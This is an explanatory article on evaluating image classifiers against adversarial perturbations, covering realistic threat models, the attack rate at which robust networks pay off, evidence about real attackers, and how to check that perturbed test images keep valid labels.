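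Other common examples have a similar weakness. A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs, and a misreading could prompt them to. A forged cheque must get past bank staff as well as the machine that reads it. In each case, the attacker would do better with a method that also works on people.

Attacks on physical objects face a further difficulty, because the attacker controls the object but not the photograph. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes such attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and put stickers on road signs that mislead a classifier. Outside the laboratory, these changes must still mislead the system at different distances and angles, in different lighting and with different cameras. A shift of a few brightness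 steps per pixel is unlikely to do so. Gilmer and colleagues note that the changes to the stop signs in the best-known experiment were far from subtle.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss a printed patch that prevents face recognition when worn on a hat. It became much less effective when its inventors tried it on other recognition systems. A conspicuous patch on the forehead may also attract the attention its wearer hopes to avoid.

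The attacker's simplest alternative is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Every classifier with a test error above zero is open to this, and adversarial training usually makes it easier. Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 4.8% of unaltered images, while their adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7%. If those rates applied to banned pictures, an uploader would need about 21 attempts on average to get one past the ordinary network and about eight to get one past the adversarially trained network.

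Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something similar for amusement. Users of a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog had posted pictures of its mistakes, which included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in costume. Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which nobody had yet defeated within its perturbation budget. When they ignored the budget and altered only the background, the network's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew a single line across the digit at a random angle, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error, without using gradients or any other knowledge of the network.

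### Why rare errors might still matter

Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, disagreed with part of this in the same paper. His co-authors had suggested that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is irrelevant in most cases. For ordinary use, what matters is how often errors occur. For security, it matters whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use the same ones against many models. The fast gradient sign method generates one image from each original. Together these images occupy zero volume, but most undefended networks misclassify nearly all of them, and an attacker knows exactly how to make them.

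The figures for Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network support him when an attacker needs to get one particular picture past it. The picture has about a 5% chance of getting through unaltered and about a 96% chance after seven steps of projected gradient descent. The test set attack is an adequate substitute only if the attacker doesn't mind which picture gets through.

There is also evidence that attackers don't need the network's parameters. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) computed perturbations on their own network and tried them on another ImageNet network, which its developers had trained to resist such transferred attacks. That second network's accuracy was 47.1%, compared with the 66.6% its developers had reported. According to NIST, attackers who use recent methods and can only submit images and observe the answers typically succeed within 1,000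 queries, far fewer than the million guesses an uploader would need against classifier A in the earlier example. But attackers may do worse outside the laboratory. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation under realistic conditions in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

Another reply to the realism argument applies even if nobody attacks the classifier. If a classifier calls one picture a panda and an apparently identical picture something else, it cannot be recognising pandas as people do, and this is worth knowing however rarely the second picture occurs. Borji suspects that much of the interest in tiny perturbations comes from the sense that something is wrong when a model errs even though the scene has hardly changed. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against paying for robust models, but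 they defend research on attacks as a way to study what models learn and why.

That is a good reason for a researcher to run the test, but a weaker reason for the plant's owner to reject a sorter, because a person and a network can use different patterns and still agree about nearly every apple. For the failure on perturbed images to be a practical objection, a tester would have to show that its cause also produces mistakes on ordinary images.

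### How common attacks would have to be

Goodfellow thought it usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. The choice between an ordinary network and a robust one then depends on how often attacks occur. Let *p* be the share of inputs that an attacker has perturbed. Suppose that a robust network scores 87% on unaltered images and 50% on attacked ones, and that an ordinary network scores 95% and 0%. These are close to Mądry and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy is

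robust: 0.87(1 − *p*) + 0.50*p*

ordinary: 0.95(1 − *p*)

The two are equal when 0.50*p* = 0.08(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.08/0.58, or about 14%. The robust network is more accurate only if attackers have perturbed more than one input in seven. In general,

threshold = accuracy lost on unaltered images ÷ (accuracy lost on unaltered images + accuracy gained on attacked images).

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph from Kannan and colleagues, who trained an ImageNet network to produce similar outputs for an image and its perturbed copy. In the graph, the threshold for this network is 7.1%. The network scored 72% on unaltered images and 27.9% under attack, while an ordinary network scored 0.7% under attack. The threshold is half the one in the example, even though this network resists fewer attacks, because the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by only about two points, according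 to the formula.

Kannan and colleagues had used only targeted attacks of up to ten steps. Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the network that Kannan and colleagues had released against targeted attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and the network's accuracy fell to 0.6%. If the defence lowers accuracy by two points on unaltered images and raises it by at most 0.6 points under attack, the threshold rises from 7.1% to nearly 80%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

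Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, so a threshold calculated from it is likely to be too low. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later work showed were weaker than first reported.

Better defences have since lowered the threshold in some cases. It is about 2% for the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, relative to Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network, although using a newer ordinary network would raise it. It is still about 15% for the average of Bunzel's thirty ImageNet networks, assuming ordinary networks score zero under attack.

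The calculation also treats all errors as equally costly. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may repay it, or a court may compel repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. If an error under attack costs *r* times as much as an ordinary error, the networks break even when

*p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.08/(0.50*r*).

When *r* is 100, the threshold falls from 14% to 0.16%. So an owner who cannot estimate the costs cannot use the threshold, even if a tester has measured the accuracies precisely.

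Raff and colleagues use a similar model but assume that a robust network makes no more errors under attack than otherwise. They calculate that if an ordinary network is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust network must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. For networks that are 95% and 87% accurate, their formula gives a threshold of 8.4% of inputs being attacks. This is lower than 14% because they assume the robust network stops the attacks, while in the example half of them succeed.

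They also count the computation needed for training, which they say can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times higher for a robust network. That seems too high for the usual method. Kannan and colleagues estimate that an attack with n steps makes training about n times longer, which would mean seven or ten times longer for commonly used attacks.

A more serious omission is that attackers respond to what the owner does. If perturbations stop working, they can crop the picture or choose another, and the robust network may be no better against those tactics. They can also keep trying. When half of all attacks fail, an uploader who only wants to get any banned picture through needs two attempts on average. The robust network then delays the attacker by an average of one upload, and makes eight more mistakes for every hundred innocent pictures.

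### What real attackers do

The threshold is of little use without some idea of how often people attack classifiers this way. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by an attacker computing gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into revealing passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages and passed them to human analysts. Most differed from anything in the training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined by hand, the attackers had used techniques known for decades. NIST describes the study as finding 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain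 pages, and lists the methods as cropping, masking and blurring. None of the attackers appeared to have used optimisation.

However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful perturbation can make a classifier confidently wrong, and the analysts would never have seen a page that the detector confidently passed as genuine. So although the study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, it is weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent. Apruzzese and colleagues said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

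There is similar evidence from a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues add that counting queries leaves out the attacker's own time. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last.

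NIST's taxonomy describes real attacks on image classifiers, but they differ from adversarial perturbations. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that protected unemployment benefits. People wore masks, showed pictures or videos of somebody else, or used deepfakes, which are computer-generated likenesses. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man had used wigs in a fraud worth $2.5 million. NIST classes these attacks as "evasion", its term for inputs that make a deployed model err, which also covers the gradient methods that researchers use. A tester can therefore cite the taxonomy to show that evasion is a real threat, but not to show that anyone perturbs pixels.

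Raff and colleagues looked for malicious attacks outside universities, mainly in ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. They excluded cases without details and cases in which people had misled a system by hand, then added some well-known published attacks. This gave them eight cases to examine, several of which were academic demonstrations. In one of the real crimes, fraudsters took $77 million from a Chinese government tax system by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass its face check. Raff and colleagues thought that fingerprints or registration in person would have been a better defence than a more robust network.

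Raff and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about Cylance's antivirus program. Researchers had reverse-engineered it and learned how to make its classifier accept malicious files. Because Cylance had to put its model on customers' computers, where anyone could study it, Raff and colleagues saw few alternatives to making the model itself robust. NIST notes that this and similar demonstrations did not lead to real-world attacks.

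*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a system that detects intruders on computer networks. It cites Apruzzese for this, so the claim does not come from a new search of the evidence.

Some attacks may have gone unrecorded, particularly if they were meant to go unnoticed. Attackers may also change their methods. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies block easier attacks, perturbing the input will eventually become the easiest one left. They say governments, banks and firms that supply models to others should prepare for it now. For most other companies, they recommend measures outside the model, such as requiring registration, checking a random sample of decisions and retraining often enough that a perturbation soon stops working.

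Some deployed systems already make it difficult to search for inputs that cause errors. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which block attacks that need many attempts. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer cannot easily tell what caused a refusal. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, make the general point that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is part of a larger system.

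### The packing plant and the website

At the packing plant, the tester should first ask who would gain from a wrong label. The staff would not, but a grower whom the plant pays for each sound apple might, and could tamper with the fruit before delivery. The grower cannot alter the pixels, though, and disguising a bruise would be far easier than working out a pattern that still causes errors on the conveyor under the lamps. If the plant has reason to suspect tampering, it should photograph some disguised bruises and test the sorter on those.

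If no one would choose the inputs to cause errors, *p* is zero and the threshold calculation favours the ordinary network. With the accuracies used above, a robust sorter would misjudge 80,000 more apples per million than the ordinary one. A failure under projected gradient descent is then no reason to reject the ordinary sorter, unless further tests link that failure to mistakes on real apples.

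The website has to plan for at least two kinds of uploader. One has a particular picture, perhaps of a former partner, and needs it to stay recognisable. Another will settle for any banned picture and can try many until the filter accepts one. If the phishing pages are a guide, both will try cropping, blurring and covering parts of the picture before anything more elaborate. The site should therefore test those changes first, and measure how many unaltered banned pictures the filter misses.

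Projected gradient descent is still useful to the website for finding failures, but less useful for ruling them out. A failure found within a small perturbation limit is a valid test case, because an uploader could submit the slightly altered picture and it would still show the same content. Finding no failure within that limit gives little evidence about how the classifier would handle an uploader who can make larger changes.

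How much such a failure matters depends on what uploaders can learn about the filter. If the site adapted a publicly available network and responds to every upload immediately, an attacker can prepare perturbations on the public version and quickly check whether they work on the site. If the site keeps its network private, delays its responses and closes accounts after a few rejected uploads, the same failure is harder to exploit. The test should also include any resizing or compression the site applies to uploads, since it may destroy a small perturbation before the image reaches the filter.

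Whether the site should use a robust filter then depends on numbers that only the site can collect. If one upload in 10,000 is an adversarial perturbation, the robust network in the example is worth using only if an error under attack does about 1,600 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The site can estimate the share of adversarial uploads by having people check a random sample, as Raff and colleagues recommend. The checkers may not see the perturbation, but they will see that the filter has allowed a banned picture. To be 95% confident that the share is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 uploads and find no such picture.

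## Check that a perturbed image is a valid input with a known label

A tester who runs projected gradient descent on the website's filter assumes that every altered picture still shows what the original showed. The tester should check separately whether each altered picture belongs to the classifier's task (input validity), whether the original's label is still correct for it (label preservation), and whether it is likely to occur in use.

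Whether an image is valid, whether its label has changed, and how likely it is to occur are separate questions. For a classifier that labels apples at a packing plant "sound" or "bruised", a photograph of a glove on the conveyor is invalid because neither label is correct, though the camera could easily take one. If software paints over a bruise, the image is still a valid picture of an apple, but its label has changed. An adversarial perturbation usually leaves a valid image with the same label, but the camera has almost no chance of producing that image.

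Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, let the ideal oracle *O* return a "garbage" answer, written ⊥, for images that no label fits. An altered copy *x*′ of an image *x* is then

valid if *O*(*x*′) ≠ ⊥;

label-preserving if *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*).

Neither condition mentions likelihood, which depends on the images met in use and which nobody can judge from one image alone.

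Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They separate this from realism, since a digitally altered image of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Other papers merge the two. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, describe validity as "the realism of the inputs", and Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, require a valid input to fall within the distribution expected from the training data. A perturbed photograph that is valid by Riccio and Tonella's definition could therefore be invalid by that of Ghobari and colleagues.

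It is also not obvious what makes a label correct. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a perturbed image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, so there is no object to check the label against. They keep the original image's label. At the packing plant, the correct label for a photograph depends on the apple itself, which an inspector could cut open to check. No apple corresponds to the perturbed image, so the tester has to rely on what an expert would see in it. The website bans pictures because of what viewers see in them, so viewers can determine the label of an altered picture as well as they can the original's.

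### Equal distances can look very different

Testers normally try to protect the label by keeping ε small. This works only if the distance between two images reflects how different they look, and often it does not. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change under any of the usual distances. Suppose a black square 100 pixels wide sits on a white background. Moving the square one pixel sideways turns one column of 100 pixels black and another white. On a scale from 0 to 1, 600 values (200 pixels in three colour channels) change by 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √600, or about 24.5.

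Tramèr and colleagues turned an ImageNet photograph of a hermit crab into one of a strawberry with an ℓ2 change of 22. They described random noise of the same ℓ2 size as imperceptible. The effect differs because a change of this size moves each value by about 14 brightness steps out of 255 when spread evenly over the image's 150,000 values, but by about 77 steps when confined to a patch 42 pixels square, which is enough to replace a small object.

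An ℓ∞ budget prevents this concentration because it limits each value separately, but the pattern of the change still matters. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. A random change of the same size looked meaningless to viewers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that noise within the budget can be obvious on a smooth, plain surface.

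A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image with the same label as *x* is closer to *x* than any image with a different label. A program that had such a distance could classify any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

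Evidence is mixed on how well approximate distances match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm fitted human perception. Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, did not fit it either, and neither did the distance between a network's internal representations of the images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS, a learned distance based on such representations, correlated well with how easily people noticed adversarial changes. Both findings could be right, because a measure can roughly rank changes by visibility and still be too inaccurate to guarantee anything about a particular image.

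### Choosing ε

A tester needs a smaller ε to keep changes invisible than to keep the label correct. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a study in which people tried to spot perturbations in 30 photographs of people at each of three budgets. They were wrong 65% of the time at 4/255, 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 therefore seems close to invisible, while many people can see changes at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, at least in large photographs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed its 330 study participants an image at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed one.

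*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.067 for perturbations of size 8/255, compared with 0.006 for resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. In *RAID* (2025), a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average rises from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Neither paper claims that its perturbations are invisible.

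A visible change doesn't necessarily alter the label. For each image *x*, let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that would make the oracle give a different label. If the perturbation budget ε is smaller than ε\*(*x*), every image within the budget keeps its original label. If ε is larger, a classifier can fail the test by correctly changing its label when people would change theirs, or pass by wrongly keeping the original label.

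Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits to try to change their correct labels. For each test image, they found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test image's pixels to match it as closely as the ℓ∞ limit allowed. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones, and the researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new one.

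| ℓ∞ budget, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Labels changed, automatic method | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling does not explain these figures. But Tramèr and colleagues designed the altered images to change people's answers. An ordinary test, such as one using projected gradient descent, is designed to change the classifier's answer, so it would probably contain fewer wrong labels at the same perturbation budget.

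The experiment is more worrying for classifiers that pass. One defence was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On images altered automatically within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even on images where people no longer accepted that label. Adversarial training had a similar effect. On digits whose label had changed after alterations of up to 0.3, a network with ordinary training agreed with people 33% of the time, and one trained against perturbations of that size never did.

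The budgets now usual for photographs are less likely to change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. But whether a budget is small enough depends on the task. Suppose a faint bruise on an apple is 10 brightness steps darker than the skin around it. A budget of 8/255 lets the search lighten every bruised pixel by 8 steps, leaving a difference of 2 that an inspector would probably miss. The correct label may then change from bruised to sound, even though the same budget is too small to turn a ship into a cat.

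The tester should therefore set ε for each task by altering images at several budgets and asking people to label them. Some of these images should be deliberate attempts to change what people see, since images that merely fool the classifier are little help in estimating ε\*(*x*). The largest budget at which people keep giving the original labels is an upper limit for ε. If a website's operators also care about invisible changes, they can report results at a smaller ε too.

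### Five generators and 220 assessors

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that test generators often give a perturbed image the same label as the original. Riccio and Tonella checked how often that label was correct for five generators.

DeepXplore changes an image's lighting or alters patches of its pixels, while DLFuzz adds slight noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (by Dunn and colleagues) both use a generative model, which is a network trained to produce images. Sinvad alters the short list of numbers that the model turns into an image, and Feature Perturbations alters the outputs of the model's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into an outline, moves the points that define the outline, and redraws the digit.

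The classifiers were for MNIST, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from the digit 5. Each generator except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, starting from pizza. Riccio and Tonella did not use DeepJanus on ImageNet because they found no suitable outline for complex photographs. They recruited 220 people online and had two of them label each image. The labellers could also answer that the image did not belong to the task.

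On average, two automated validators accepted 84% of the images. The table gives the human results, in the order MNIST / SVHN / ImageNet.

| Generator | Valid, according to people | Original label kept, among valid images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 77% / 90% | 92% / 79% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 96% / 100% | 99% / 50% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 90% / 60% | 58% / 9% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 81% / 100% | 54% / 46% / 100% |
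| DeepJanus | 100% / 61% / none | 93% / 9% / none |

DLFuzz did best on validity because its changes are slight. DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some images almost completely white or black. Sinvad can draw convincing house numbers, but it often draws a different number from the one it started with. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad strays further than Feature Perturbations because it does not keep the generative model's internal values within the range seen in training. DeepJanus works well on MNIST, where an outline captures nearly everything about a digit. It works badly on coloured photographs because it reduces them to black and white.

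These differences affect how many of the reported failures are real. Both assessors judged 67 of Sinvad's 100 house-number images valid, but they saw the original digit in only about six of those (9%). If Sinvad turns a 5 into an image that people read as a 1, a classifier that labels it "1" is correct. Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap for their own generator, where about 90% of the failing inputs were valid and about 70% kept their label.

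DLFuzz's 50% on SVHN is surprising for a method that adds only slight noise. Riccio and Tonella note that such generators either set no limit on distance or limit only each individual change, and these changes can add up. The photographs may also contribute to the result. They are small and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, so people might misread some of the originals too. A tester can separate the two causes by having people label the unaltered images as well.

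The validity figures are also somewhat too high. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity, which was about 27% of the SVHN house-number images. Their definition requires a person to label a valid image confidently, so disagreement is evidence against validity. If these images counted as invalid, DeepXplore's figure for SVHN would fall from 77% to 52%. The ImageNet samples are very small, and Sinvad's 60% is six images out of ten.

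### How automated validators work

People are too slow to check every test, so Riccio and Tonella also examined two validators that use an autoencoder. This consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the list. Developers train both on the classifier's training images, so they rebuild similar images accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. In the simpler version, the validator calculates the reconstruction error,

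*e*(*x*) = the difference between *x* and decoder(encoder(*x*)),

and accepts the image if *e*(*x*) is no greater than a threshold τ.

The validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on training images and picks the threshold that would reject a chosen share of ordinary images (0.01% in this study). DAIV also needs images that do not belong to the task, such as clothes for a digit classifier, and picks the threshold that best separates them from ordinary images.

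The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average, but this is weak evidence that they can detect invalid images, because people found most of the images valid. On the ImageNet task, both validators accepted every image, so they agreed with people only on the 87% that people also accepted. Across MNIST and ImageNet, pairs of assessors agreed that 25 images were invalid, and both validators accepted all 25.

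The autoencoders also rejected images that people could read easily. People accepted all the DLFuzz MNIST digits they agreed on, but DAIV accepted only 37%. MNIST backgrounds are completely black, so faint background noise makes a digit unlike anything in the training data without making it harder to read. Reconstruction error therefore measures how closely an image resembles the training images, which is closer to likelihood than to validity. It also doesn't show whether the label is still correct, since a 5 that has been changed into a perfect 1 has a low error. The website's tester should not discard a perturbed picture just because an autoencoder rejects it.

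Ghobari and colleagues built a validator, HiL-TV, that compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including SSIM and reconstruction error. A small classifier uses these measures to predict whether the change is acceptable. When the classifier's confidence falls below a set level, a person judges some of the uncertain pairs, and HiL-TV adds the answers to its training data and repeats the process, an approach called active learning. They tested HiL-TV on photographs of South Korean power-line equipment with artificial snow, rain and fog, and on altered CIFAR-10 images.

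HiL-TV's average accuracy was 97%. With the same number of human labels, using several measures raised accuracy by 15 percentage points over a single autoencoder threshold, and active learning added another 7.5 points. On the power-line images, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs and 99% when they labelled 43%. People had to label 48.8% and 82.1% of the CIFAR-10 pairs to reach the same accuracies.

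Those last figures include the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct by definition. At 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the machine labelled only 17.9% of the pairs and got about 5.6% of those wrong. "Valid" also means something different in each collection. For CIFAR-10, an altered image is valid if people gave it the same label as the original. For the power lines, it must also be free of unnatural lighting and objects added by the software.

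A generator can also produce fewer bad images in the first place. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, used a generative model and moved each image's internal description *w* towards the average description *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*).

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical but less varied images. On MNIST, two annotators accepted 11 of 25 test cases (44%) at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 (80%) at ψ = 0.6, but only 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the best result was 17, up from 13. With 25 images per setting, the 95% confidence intervals on MNIST are about 24% to 65% at ψ = 1 and 59% to 93% at ψ = 0.6, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. The annotators were asked only whether each image was a valid example of its class, so a "no" could mean either an unreadable image or a changed label.

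### Whether small perturbations sway people

All these checks treat human labels as the standard, which would be a problem if adversarial perturbations also misled people. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on 38 people. They blurred the images to imitate the eye, then computed perturbations against ten networks at once, with an ℓ∞ limit of 32 brightness steps. Participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

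As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but removed its match with the picture. People made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbation. In another condition, neither label was correct, so participants might see an aeroplane and have to choose "cat" or "dog". They chose the label that the perturbation favoured more often than chance, which poor image quality alone would not explain.

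Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that, in an experiment with the same design and number of participants, the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval). The effect was medium-sized, at 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Other participants, who could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that such large perturbations may simply hide parts of the animal.

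They therefore ran further experiments with budgets from 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. In one, each of 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might choose which of two copies of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. At a budget of 2, people chose the copy perturbed towards the given class about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small (Cohen's *d* of about 0.2) but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget.

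An older dispute concerns whether adversarial images look to people like the labels networks give them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict a network's label, even for patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replies that the agreement was weak, partly reflected guesses from superficial features such as colour, and fell nearly to chance under better controls. This criticism mostly concerns conspicuous patterns. It applies less to the omelettes, because participants' choices between the same two copies changed when the question changed.

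People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to label single images, even at a budget of 16. For clear photographs, a tester can therefore safely keep the original label at the usual budgets. A 52% preference does not mean that 2% of labels are wrong, because nobody in the omelette experiment had to believe that the picture showed a cat.

Labels are less certain for borderline images. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog and looked more like one after a perturbation with a budget of only 8. Apples with faint bruises would also be borderline. For these images, the tester should record how many people chose each label instead of treating one label as certain.

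### Checking a sample of generated tests

A tester can check labels without having people look at every image. The numbers here are suggestions, and a task with serious consequences would justify larger ones.

1. Write down the permitted labels and add two more answers, "none of these" and "cannot tell".
2. Draw 200 failing tests at random, and another 200 tests that the classifier passed. Passing tests can have wrong labels too, as the altered MNIST digits showed.
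3. Mix in the unaltered originals, but never show one person both versions of a picture. Hide the original label and the classifier's answer.
4. Ask at least three people to label each image, with no time limit. Use experts where the label needs expertise: at the power-line company, specialists had to check whether altered photographs still showed the same defects.
5. Count an image as invalid if most people answer "none of these", and as relabelled if most choose a different label. Report images without a majority as doubtful instead of dropping them.
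6. Compare the results with those for the originals. If people reject the label of 6% of altered images and 5% of originals, the perturbation is responsible for little of the problem.
7. Correct the number of failures. If the classifier failed 400 tests and people confirm the original label for 180 of the 200 sampled, about 360 of the failures are genuine. If many labels have changed, reduce ε and repeat the check.
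8. Estimate separately how likely such images are in use, from what the camera can produce or what an uploader can submit.

If people find no changed labels among 200 sampled tests, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of all the tests have changed labels. That may be enough for the website's filter. But if a classifier fails only 1% of the tests, changed labels could account for every failure, so people should check every failing image.

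## Compare adversarial failures with errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial failures and ordinary mistakes have a common cause. In their account, a classifier that errs on even a small share of noisy images will usually also misclassify images very close to the clean ones. If they are right, the apple plant cannot dismiss a failure under projected gradient descent just because its camera will never produce that exact image. Every camera produces some noise, so the argument applies to the plant as well as the website. How much it matters for the plant depends on how noisy the camera is.

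### Why errors in noise suggest errors nearby

The argument starts with a linear classifier like the toy fruit sorter, which only adds up weighted pixel values. The boundary between its labels is a plane, so the error set around a correctly classified image *x*₀ is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of that plane. Let *d* be the ℓ2 distance from *x*₀ to the plane.

Now add Gaussian noise, so that every pixel value changes by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Movement parallel to the plane has no effect on the label. Only movement straight towards the plane counts, and this is a weighted sum of the pixel changes in which the squared weights add up to 1. Such a sum also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noisy copy is an error if it has moved more than *d* towards the plane.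 Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and let Φ(*t*) be the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below *t*. Then

μ = Φ(−*d*/σ).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the matching value of *t*. Applying it to both sides gives

*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative whenever μ is below one half.

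Ford and colleagues take a classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from *x*₀. A typical noisy copy is much further away, at about σ√*n*, because its squared distance from *x*₀ is the sum of *n* squared pixel changes that average σ² each. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this distance is 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. The noise has a standard deviation of about 25 brightness steps per value, while a change of length 0.23, spread evenly, moves each value by about one step.

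The gap comes from the number of dimensions, because each extra pixel lengthens the noise but not its component toward the plane. With only three values, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away from the original, closer than the nearest error. The same is true of the four-pixel fruit photograph. Noise strong enough to cause errors 1% of the time would have a typical length of 5.4 brightness steps, and the nearest error is 6.3 steps away. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,000 values, noise with the same error rate would be about 167 times as long as the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

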